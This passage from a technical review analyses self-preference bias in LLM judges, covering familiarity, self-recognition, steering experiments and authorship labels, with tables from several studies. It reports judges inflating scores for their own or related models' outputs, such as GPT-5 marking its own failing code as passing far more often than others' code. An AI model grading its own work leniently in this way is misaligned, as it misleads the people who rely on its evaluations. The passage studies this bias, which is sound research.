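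Wataoka and colleagues looked for such pairs among the Chatbot Arena conversations. For each pair, they computed each answer's perplexity given the user's request and took the difference. They sorted the pairs into bins by that difference, then counted how often the judge and the human voters chose answer A in each bin. If predictable answers win only because they are better, the judge should favour them about as much as the voters do, whereas a judge with a familiarity bias should favour them more.

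Next they split each bin into pairs that contained one of the judge's own answers and pairs that did not. If familiarity fully explains self-preference, the judge should choose its own text no more often than other text at the same perplexity difference.

| Judge | Self-preference against human votes | Favoured predictable answers more than voters did | Treated own and other text alike at equal perplexity |
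|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Highest | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | Clear | Yes | Yes |
| Koala-13B | Clear | Yes | Yes |
| Vicuna-7B | Near zero | Yes | Yes |
| OASST-Pythia-12B | Below zero | Yes | Yes |
| Dolly-v2-12B | Below zero | No clear excess | No |
| StableLM-7B | Below zero | No | No |

Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B fit the familiarity explanation in every respect. The evidence on Dolly is unclear, because Wataoka and colleagues report in one place that it favoured predictable answers and in another that it did not.

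OASST-Pythia fits the familiarity explanation less well. Its own text was predictable to it, and it favoured predictable text more than voters did, but its self-preference score was negative. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same judging errors can raise a strong model's score and push a weak model's score below zero.

The biggest gap in the test is GPT-4, the most biased judge, because Wataoka and colleagues could not get its perplexities. They used several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as stronger substitutes, and all of them responded to perplexity more than the voters did. But the Chatbot Arena data contained no answers by these models, so the decisive half of the test, which compares how judges treat their own text and other text, used only small models from 2023.

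Wataoka and colleagues offer an explanation for GPT-4 that hardly involves perplexity. In the cases they read, the difference between the answers was often one of style, as with the caveat before the list of blue items. They suggest that GPT-4 may choose between answers of similar quality by how well each follows the policies it has learned, which would make those policies its standard for judging.

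### What perplexity may stand in for

This evidence is all correlational, and perplexity is correlated with other properties that might influence a judge, such as correctness. A model that has learned some geography gives "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, so a judge that picks the more predictable answer is often picking the correct one.

The comparison with voters fully removes this effect only if judges and voters make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 80% of the pairs in some bin. Voters who err 20% of the time will choose it in 68% of pairs, and a judge that errs 5% of the time will choose it in 77%. The judge will seem to prefer predictable text, although it responds only to quality. A lower error rate is a poor explanation of Vicuna-7B's results, because that model probably errs more than people do, but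 it is a better explanation of the larger Llama models' results.

Length can also be confounded with familiarity. Later tokens have more context behind them and are often easier to predict, and repetition makes them easier still. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers with a reworded copy of a list, they very likely lowered the perplexity per token as well as adding length, so a judge that preferred the padded answers could have been biased toward length or toward low perplexity.

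In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) raised the possibility that likelihood explains self-preference, some months before Wataoka's group tested it. Ohi's group asked GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B to score short texts on several criteria, subtracted human scores rescaled to match, and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A result of 0 means no likelihood bias and 1 means a very strong one. The overall results were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama2-13B on sentences that put structured data into words, and 0.43 and 0.21 on grammar corrections.

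The figure for GPT-3.5 is harder to interpret because Ohi and colleagues did not have access to its probabilities and used Llama2-13B's instead. GPT-3.5's larger bias is therefore towards text that is predictable to a different model. That looks more like a preference for plain, common wording than for text familiar to the judge.

Their measure also depends on length. It uses the log-probability of the whole text without dividing by the number of tokens, so at a perplexity of 4, a 10-token text scores −13.9 and a 20-token text scores −27.7. A sentence that leaves out some of the data is shorter and therefore more probable. A judge that failed to notice omissions would overrate such sentences and appear to have a likelihood bias. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5's bias was stronger on data coverage (0.40) than on fluency (0.26).

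### Judges and their relatives

If judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, they should also favour text by closely related models, which learned from similar data. *Who Judges Matters* tests this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own output.

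To keep answer quality from distorting the result, the study compares, for example, how much Qwen judges and other judges support Qwen answers. On this measure, judges from every family favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Judges also predicted text from their own model family much better than text from other families. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for their own family and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, being from the judge's family added 0.299 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Adding predictability to the regression reduced this by 61%, to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. For two otherwise equal answers, this lowers the same-family answer's chance of winning from 57% to 53%.

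The 61% does not measure how much of the bias familiarity causes, because coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added even without any causal link. A shared cause, such as similar training data, could make related models' text both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be favoured. The study also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a judge that favours only its own answers, because none of the answers here were its own. *Who Judges Matters* also lists a 2024 study by Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara among earlier findings that judges can favour text they find easy to predict.

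### Self-preference on a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer judges and tested familiarity against two alternative explanations. The judges marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, rather than choosing between answers. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both wrote and judged the answers.

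A program can check every criterion on two of the three benchmarks. IFEval gives instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench runs code against unit tests, 5,685 in this case. The third, HealthBench, uses doctors' criteria for medical conversations, and the reference label was the majority vote of five large judge models.

The measure is a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the judge marks as met}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it marks as met}}$$

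GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the unit tests that its own code failed (128 of 337), but only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code failed. The ratio of these rates is about 20, whereas a judge that is equally lenient to its own code and unrelated models' code has a ratio of 1. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company as GPT-5, had a ratio of 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1 on this benchmark.

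Models that program well make subtler mistakes, which could inflate the ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at tests that GPT-5 and one capable competitor had both failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the competitor's, depending on the competitor. But GPT-5 could still have misread the problems in the same way when judging as when writing the code, which would look like favouritism.

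The IFEval results suggest that this matters. IFEval instructions such as a ban on commas are hard to misunderstand, and the bias on that benchmark was small. Most ratios lay between 1.0 and 1.3, and Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant excess for only two judges. On HealthBench, the ratio was reliably above 1 for six judges and reliably below 1 for four. The bias can still affect a leaderboard, since GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than how it scored other models would predict.

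On IFEval, judges favoured themselves more when they compared two answers directly than when they went through a checklist, perhaps because a direct comparison makes their own text easier to pick out. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. More reasoning did not reduce GPT-5's self-preference on IFEval, where its ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of effort. A majority vote of five judges was still about 4 times as likely to pass failed code from GPT-5 as failed code from unrelated models.

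To test the familiarity explanation, Pombal and colleagues took the answers each judge had marked, sorted them into quarters by perplexity, and recomputed the ratio within each quarter. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then computed separate ratios for the judge's own answers that it claimed and those it did not. Both checks cover only the nine open models. The first column below is the plain average of those nine judges' ratios before sorting.

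| Benchmark | All answers | Lowest-perplexity quarter (95% interval) | Own answers it recognised | Own answers it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |

The evidence on whether perplexity accounts for self-preference is mixed. Pombal and colleagues conclude that it does not, since the ratio stayed above 1 in the lowest quarter on two benchmarks. But the excess disappeared on IFEval, and these nine judges had no average excess to explain on HealthBench. A sizeable excess remained only on LiveCodeBench, and its interval is wide enough to allow either a small remainder or no reduction at all. GPT-oss-120B also dominates the LiveCodeBench average, which would be 1.27 without it.

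Each quarter also covers a wide range of perplexities. Judges' own answers cluster at the predictable end, so even within the lowest quarter they may be more predictable than the answers they are compared with. If the judge in the worked example had perplexities of 1.5 for its own answers and 2 for the others in that quarter, familiarity alone would still give its own answers 59% of the wins. The upper quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to show whether familiarity explains the preference. For the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, the estimate is 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

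Recognition separated the LiveCodeBench answers better than perplexity did. Judges were lenient towards their own failed code when they claimed it as theirs (1.88) and strict when they did not (0.72). This favours the identity account, but a judge might also claim code because it mistakenly believes the code is correct, and that belief would explain both the claim and the pass mark.

Answer length also mattered. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady trend. Pombal and colleagues think longer answers are harder to check. When a judge can't find the fault in a long program, any bias can more easily decide the verdict, whether that bias comes from familiarity, recognition or a repeated misreading.

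GPT-5 had the largest bias, but its probabilities were not available, so the study could not test whether its leniency followed perplexity. The earlier study also left its most biased judge, GPT-4, untested on this point.

### English answers and other languages

Judges' preference for English answers is a separate check on how much perplexity can explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer, in English and 14 other languages. The prompt told the judges to disregard the language. When only one answer was in English, most of the judges leaned towards it, whether or not it was correct.

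English dominates the training data of most models, so familiarity could explain this. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in most detail on M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained to judge in many languages. A bare answer from a dataset can have high perplexity, meaning the model assigns it a low probability, just because the model would have phrased it differently. To avoid this problem, they had the judge answer each question freely, used GPT-4.1 to rephrase the dataset's answer to match, and computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

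The correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. The familiarity explanation predicts a negative correlation, but a correlation of this size means that perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Zhou and colleagues found that adding language to a regression on perplexity improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

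Zhou and colleagues warn that their perplexities are noisy and that noise would make the language effect look too large. If half of the variation in measured perplexity were noise, a true correlation of −0.49 would show up as −0.35. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. Models usually split Yoruba words into more tokens than English words, and the later tokens in a word are often easy to guess, so perplexity per token can make Yoruba look more familiar than it is.

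The study therefore doesn't rule out a large role for familiarity in a broader sense. But it shows that perplexity, as researchers can measure it, leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained even when authorship isn't a factor.

### Changing predictability directly

Sorting pairs by perplexity cannot rule out a third factor. *Who Judges Matters* identifies a better experiment, which is to vary predictability while holding quality fixed. One version would replace ordinary words in the judge's own answer with rarer synonyms until that answer had a higher perplexity for the judge than the rival's. But rarer words can make the answer worse, and they may also hide which answer is the judge's own, as the style rewriting by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues may have done.

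Another version of the test would change the judge instead of the answers. A researcher could train a copy of the judge on a few thousand other answers by the rival, so that the rival's style became predictable to it, and then repeat the original comparisons. If the copy now preferred the rival's answers, familiarity would be the natural explanation, since the answers themselves would be the same. The researcher would still need to check that the training had not changed the judge's standards, for instance by having both the original judge and the copy judge answers from two unrelated models.

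Correcting the bias is weaker evidence, but researchers have tried it. Ohi and colleagues put eight example texts with their human scores in the judge's prompt, choosing texts where likelihood had most distorted the judge's scores. On the data-to-text task, Llama2-13B's likelihood bias was 0.17 with randomly chosen examples and 0.02 with these. GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both judges' scores also agreed more closely with human scores, though the improvement was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5.

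The examples did not change how predictable the texts were, so the link between predictability and score in Llama2-13B was not fixed. That suggests a standard that the model adjusts when the user shows what she wants. GPT-3.5's resistance to the examples looks more like an error, but its result is hard to interpret because the probabilities came from another model.

There may also be less self-preference for familiarity to explain than it first seemed, because Roytburg and colleagues could match most of the measured self-preference with other models' wrong answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that blind self-preference vanished under controls when models chose from a pool of ready-made sentences, which gave judges no writing style to find familiar. Both results are compatible with a familiarity effect on ordinary prose, but neither study measured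 that effect.

### Familiarity and genuine preference

Human tastes suggest that a preference can be genuine even if it comes only from familiarity, though people often treat familiarity as a reason to deny that a judge has a genuine preference. Someone who has heard a song on the radio all summer may come to like it merely because she has heard it so often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Repetition caused her to like the song, but she does like it, and she might buy the record.

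The comparison shows that a preference can be real even if its cause is mundane, but it doesn't show that a judge likes anything. The listener's liking also affects what she does when she isn't rating, and it's hard to find an equivalent for a judge. A judge writes predictable text itself, but this isn't evidence of liking, because any language model does that whether or not it likes such text.

More importantly, even a real liking for predictable text would not be self-preference, because the judge would be favouring a kind of text that happens to include its own answers. Similarly, a man who is fond of the accent he grew up with will warm to any stranger who has it, and he isn't favouring himself. If the judge's liking reflects a standard, that standard is plain or conventional writing.

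The clearest case is a rival whose text is more predictable to the judge than the judge's own. That can happen when the rival writes more conventionally, or when its developers trained it on the judge's output. If the perplexity were 8 for its own answer and 4 for the rival's, the judge in the worked example would pick its own answer only 30% of the time, instead of its usual 70%. Four of the six judges in Wataoka and colleagues' comparison behaved roughly like this. Perplexity affected how they judged their own text much as it affected how they judged other models' text.

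A judge that wanted its own answers to win should not vote for a rival's more predictable answer if it knew which answer was its own. In a blind comparison, though, it might not know, and it may use predictability to guess. It would then mistake the rival's predictable answer for its own and vote for it. Telling the judge who wrote each answer would separate the two explanations. A judge influenced only by familiarity would still choose the rival's answer, while one that wanted to win would switch to its own.

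## Testing whether judges recognise and favour their own text

In a blind comparison, a judge can favour an answer for being its own only if it somehow detects which answer it wrote. Researchers call this ability self-recognition, and they test it by removing the names from the texts and asking the model which one it wrote.

### Measuring self-recognition

In the pairwise test, the model sees two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. A model that guesses will be right 50% of the time. In the single-text test, it answers yes or no to whether it wrote the text in front of it, and an ordinary accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose ten models write 100 texts each. A model that always answers "no" is right about 900 of the 1,000 texts without recognising anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the model's own texts and other texts equal weight:

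$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of its own texts it claims} + \text{share of other texts it disowns}}{2}$$

A model that always answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a text is wrong about all of its own texts and right about all the others. If half the texts are its own, it scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses.

A careless prompt can also inflate the score. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models which of two programs a named model had written. An early version of their prompt listed the models' names in the same order as their programs, and most judges scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

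### The original evidence

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the main source of the claim that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The study used 1,000 news articles, each with a human-written summary, from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model also summarised the articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the human writers and the other models, with each pair shown in both orders. In one prompt the model had to choose the better summary, and in a separate prompt it had to choose the one it had written. The average probability it gave its own summaries was its self-preference score on the first prompt and its self-recognition score on the second.

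GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models. In the single-text test, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, and it rarely labelled any summary as its own, including those it had written.

To vary self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the rest for testing. After training, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one dataset had a similar effect on the other dataset. Recognition and self-preference were also correlated across individual pairs of summaries. Even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer its own XSUM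 summaries more strongly when it recognised them more confidently (a rank correlation of 0.41).

Training might have changed self-preference for some reason unrelated to recognition. As a control, they trained separate copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They trained two more copies, one to always answer "1" and the other to answer at random. All these copies fell on the same line relating recognition to self-preference, so no control task raised self-preference without also raising recognition.

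However, a side effect of training that changes both scores could also produce the linear relationship between recognition and preference. Before training, Llama 2 reversed its choice on 89% of pairs when the order of the texts changed. A model that chooses by position scores about 0.5 on both recognition and preference, regardless of what the texts contain. If training makes it choose by content instead, both scores can move away from 0.5 together without either causing the other to change.

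Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence for causation initial. They use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote the text, and don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. They also didn't establish which summaries were better, so some of the self-preference they measured may have been justified.

### Three causal stories

Recognition may cause the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues suggest. The judge registers that a text is its own and marks it up.

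The preference may instead cause the claims of authorship. Suppose a judge prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs for a reason unrelated to recognition, and when asked which summary it wrote, it names the one it finds better. Its recognition score will also be 70%. If training raises its preference to 80%, its recognition score will rise to 80% too. Plotted against each other, the two scores will form a straight line even though the judge doesn't recognise its own summaries.

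A shared style may instead cause both the recognition and the preference. For example, a cheerful tone could make a judge rate a text highly and also guess that it wrote the text.

Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation, that training had improved the models' writing and so made it easier to recognise. They found no improvement, as judges gave the trained models' summaries an average score of only 0.46 against the original models' summaries. This leaves open whether a judge labels as its own the text it already prefers.

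The best way to distinguish these explanations is to change which text the judge identifies as its own without changing any words. The verdict should change if recognition causes the preference and stay the same if it doesn't.

### Steering a sense of authorship

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers, called a direction, that differs between two kinds of input. They can then add the pattern while the model runs, a method called steering, and see what changes.

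In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that was linked to authorship. In the single-text test, the model distinguished its own texts from human texts with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets. The base model, which had no training as an assistant, performed at chance. To find the direction, they computed the average difference in the assistant model's internal activity between its own texts and the human ones, using 290 pairs that it had attributed correctly.

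Adding this direction near the middle of the network, at a suitable strength, made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Removing the direction completely reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Applying it only to the text being examined, a method called "colouring", also changed the model's answer about who had written that text.

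The steering had side effects. Subtracting the direction strongly enough modestly affected an unrelated yes-or-no task, though adding it did not. Steering also made the model claim to have written a news report about election lawsuits.

The direction may represent something broader than "I wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheery and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. When the texts were the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing, but mostly not from other chat models' writing. A direction built from the contrast with human writing could therefore represent the general manner of a chat assistant. The direction also carries only a little of the information the model uses. Removing it from the texts lowered the probability of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no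 effect.

Perplexity didn't explain which texts the model claimed as its own, and its correlation with those claims was never above 0.16. In most comparisons, the model would have identified its own text more accurately by simply choosing the more predictable one. So the model doesn't seem to rely on familiarity to decide which text it wrote, though familiarity may still affect verdicts.

Ackerman and Panickssery showed that an internal representation can control whether a model claims to have written a text. The main gap is that they did not measure whether the model then rates the text higher.

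### Steering self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered the verdicts themselves. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models also judged which summary was better, and Llama's choice of its own summary counted as unjustified if most of them preferred GPT-3.5's.

They built some steering directions by taking the average difference in internal activity between biased and unbiased verdicts, and others by searching for a direction that would make the model give the desired answer. For comparison, they trained the model on the reference verdicts. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed. An ideal correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

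| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged direction, blind | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged direction, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised direction, blind | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised direction, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Training on reference verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged directions reversed most of Llama's votes for its own summaries, deserved or not, but few of its votes for GPT-3.5's, so they mostly pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5. They could be acting on a sense of "mine", but every pair contained a summary by GPT-3.5, so they could also be making the judge prefer that model's style. Applying them to pairs of summaries by two other models would help to distinguish these explanations, because a direction that represents "mine" should have little effect when neither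 summary is Llama's.

The 97% also depends on doubtful labels. People who checked 283 of the reference verdicts agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of those that made Llama's vote count as unjustified. In most of the cases that looked like bias, they sided with Llama. Steering therefore shows that the verdicts are easy to change, but gives little evidence of what caused them.

### Disguising the author

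Another approach is to change the text so that the judge no longer recognises it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about long passages, with an explanation for each answer. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In these cases, judges tended to identify the answer they preferred as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

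They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Results for four of the judges were as follows.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: before | After | Self-recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
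| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Both recognition and undeserved self-preference fell, as the first causal explanation predicts, but the effects were small. Mistral Small's results are also hard to explain this way, because the model rarely identified its own answers yet picked its own wrong answer in about 73% of the cases it decided consistently.

To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and they found no difference in quality. Judges that had written neither answer also reacted much less to the same edits. Lower quality therefore probably doesn't explain the judges' reactions to edits of their own answers, but familiarity still might. An unexpected synonym should raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it, so a judge that favoured predictable text would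 also react most to edits of its own answer.

The edits somewhat reduced accuracy where judges had been right to prefer their own text. Overall accuracy, including those cases, rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the remaining bias, but recognition and undeserved self-preference both increased. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the two no longer differed in style. It may well have identified that answer as its own for the same reason. This is the second causal story, or close to it, and could also account for part of the 0.63 correlation.

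But agreement can't explain the whole preference. Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so that the judge's accompanied its rival's answer and the rival's accompanied the judge's. The three stronger judges were more likely to pick the rival's correct answer when it came with their own explanation. They were responding to something in how the explanation was written, which could be its style, its predictability or a sense of authorship.

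Rewriting programs separated preference from recognition more clearly. When Llama-3.3-70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, a change in coding style raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own programs stayed at about 14%. The samples were apparently small, but with recognition unchanged, it is hard to see how a loss of recognition could have caused the improvement.

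### How well judges recognise their own text

Later studies have generally found weaker self-recognition than the first one did. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, identify the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated these families with high quality. GPT-5 once ruled out its own name on the grounds that OpenAI had not released a model called GPT-5, so some failures may come from not knowing the models' names rather than from not recognising their style.

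Judges also claim good-looking text as their own. In Barkhordar and Thapa's pairwise test, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own programs 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% against GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest programs, scored about 30% against every opponent, far enough below 50% to show that it could tell the programs apart but usually claimed the wrong one. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was the longer of the two. In the single-text test, balanced accuracy was 49% to 58%.

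Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations from the programs and gave local variables neutral names. Recognition fell to chance in ten of twelve repeated tests, and Claude Haiku stopped favouring its own programs. A simple classifier trained on the programs could still identify most of their authors, so the judges weren't using all the information available. This fits judges responding to a shared style better than it fits their having a specific sense of authorship.

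St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that the format of the test greatly affects how well models recognise their own text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text better when shown a pair of texts than when shown one. They also did better when the other text came from a weaker model than when it came from a stronger one, whose text they often claimed as their own. The results were very similar when the researchers asked models which text was better instead of which was their own. Preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in pairwise recognition, depending on the type of text.

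Judges did still seem to recognise their own text to some extent. For 17 of 23 judge configurations, estimated accuracy at picking their own text from a pair was reliably above 50%, even when the other text came from a model that human voters rated equally. But a judge would show the same pattern if it overrated its own style and labelled whichever text it preferred as its own.

St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the earlier training experiment with newer models. Training a model to recognise its own text raised its preference for that text by a median of 25 points when it compared pairs and 7 points when it judged single texts. The training could also increase self-preference when the model ranked answers for AlpacaEval. This is the best recent support for the first causal explanation. However, the pairwise prompts about authorship and quality were nearly identical, so the model may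 have learned to pick text in its own style whenever it saw two texts.

Better models may not soon settle whether judges recognise and favour their own text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest systems can tell human writing from AI writing, but that the styles of different models are converging, which makes it much harder to identify which model wrote a text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in data where models favoured AI writing in general.

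### Whether recognition can carry the effect

Weak recognition limits how much self-preference it can cause. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge identifies its own with probability $a$. It then picks whichever answer it takes to be its own with probability $p$. The chance that it picks its own answer is

$$P(\text{own}) = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge votes for the answer it takes to be its own with probability $p$ = 0.70. If its recognition is perfect, it picks its own answer 70% of the time. This falls to 59% with GPT-4's recognition accuracy of 73.5%, and to 52% with an accuracy of 55%. Even a judge that always voted for the answer it took to be its own would pick its own answer only as often as it recognised it.

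In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was 36 percentage points more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own than when an unrelated model had written it. The highest balanced accuracy in Barkhordar and Thapa's single-program tests was 58%, which means that a model claimed its own programs at most 16 points more often than it claimed others. Even if GPT-5 passed everything it claimed and nothing else, recognition at that level would create a gap of only 16 points. The two studies used different programs, so GPT-5 may have recognised its code more easily in one than in the other. Still, something else probably contributed, such as GPT-5 misreading a problem both when it wrote the code and when it judged it.

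This limit applies to recognition that a model can report. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs of recognition that a model may not report. They had five open models read answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

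They traced part of this effect to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. This recognition is therefore close to familiarity, and a judge that used it might favour any predictable text. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-70B could report that someone else had written the opening of its reply, and its report depended on different internal information. G. and Lindsey suggest that this difference may explain why perplexity can affect verdicts but not claims of authorship. But noticing an opening on an unexpected topic is different from recognising one's own finished answer, and neither experiment measured a judge's verdicts.

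### What recognition would show about goals

In a blind comparison, a judge can favour an answer for being its own only if an internal representation of authorship affects its verdicts. Ackerman and Panickssery found a representation in one small model that affects whether the model claims to have written a text. The natural next experiment is to add this representation to the model's activations while it reads a rival's answer, then ask it which answer is better. If the judge switched to the rival's answer, with every word unchanged, that would be strong evidence for the identity account. The researcher would need to repeat the test with a representation of cheerful tone, in case the first intervention had only made the answer seem friendlier.

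Even then, the judge might score its own text higher regardless of what happened to the winning answer, so the result would not show that it was pursuing an outcome.

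## Testing the effect of telling a judge who wrote the answer

A researcher can show a judge the same text twice, once with a note saying the judge wrote it and once with a note saying another model did. Because the words are the same, neither quality nor familiarity can explain a change in the score.

Researchers can also give the judge a false note about who wrote the answer, to test whether it responds to the real author or the stated one. The judge doesn't need to recognise its own text, which most judges do poorly. But the test can't show whether a judge would have worked out the authorship without the note.

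### Self-preference without prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, an August 2026 study from the South Korean university KAIST, had ten models judge material that none of them had written. The researchers started with 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. No model wrote a story, but their choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

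All ten models then scored every selection three times without labels. They gave marks from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether its elements depend on each other for their meaning).

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. The gap was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B marked their own selections down by 0.67 and 0.90 points. Nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi's own high marks for them may have been accurate.

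To allow for such differences, the researchers fitted a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\cdot\text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

The three $u$ terms account for how generous each judge is, how good each model's selections tend to be, and what is particular to each selection. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is how many extra points judges give their own selections after these adjustments. It was 0.18 with all ten judges and 0.003 (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

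For each criterion, those two judges had given one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. A judge like that can appear to favour itself without doing so. Suppose the other judges give a model's selections 4 on average and everyone else's 5, while the model itself gives 6 to everything. The regression predicts that the model will score its own selections about a point lower than the rest. Because the model scores them all the same, the regression counts that point as self-preference.

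The researchers also ran a version that kept all ten judges and let the self-preference effect differ between them. The average effect was still 0.18 points, but its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, more than twice the average. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, and an average near zero would not show either effect.

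Because the sentences were shared, there were no differences in wording for the judges to find familiar. The blind result therefore doesn't rule out familiarity, although the researchers take it as evidence against it. The result also doesn't settle whether the identity account is right, because the judges may not have recognised their own selections.

### "Your own selection"

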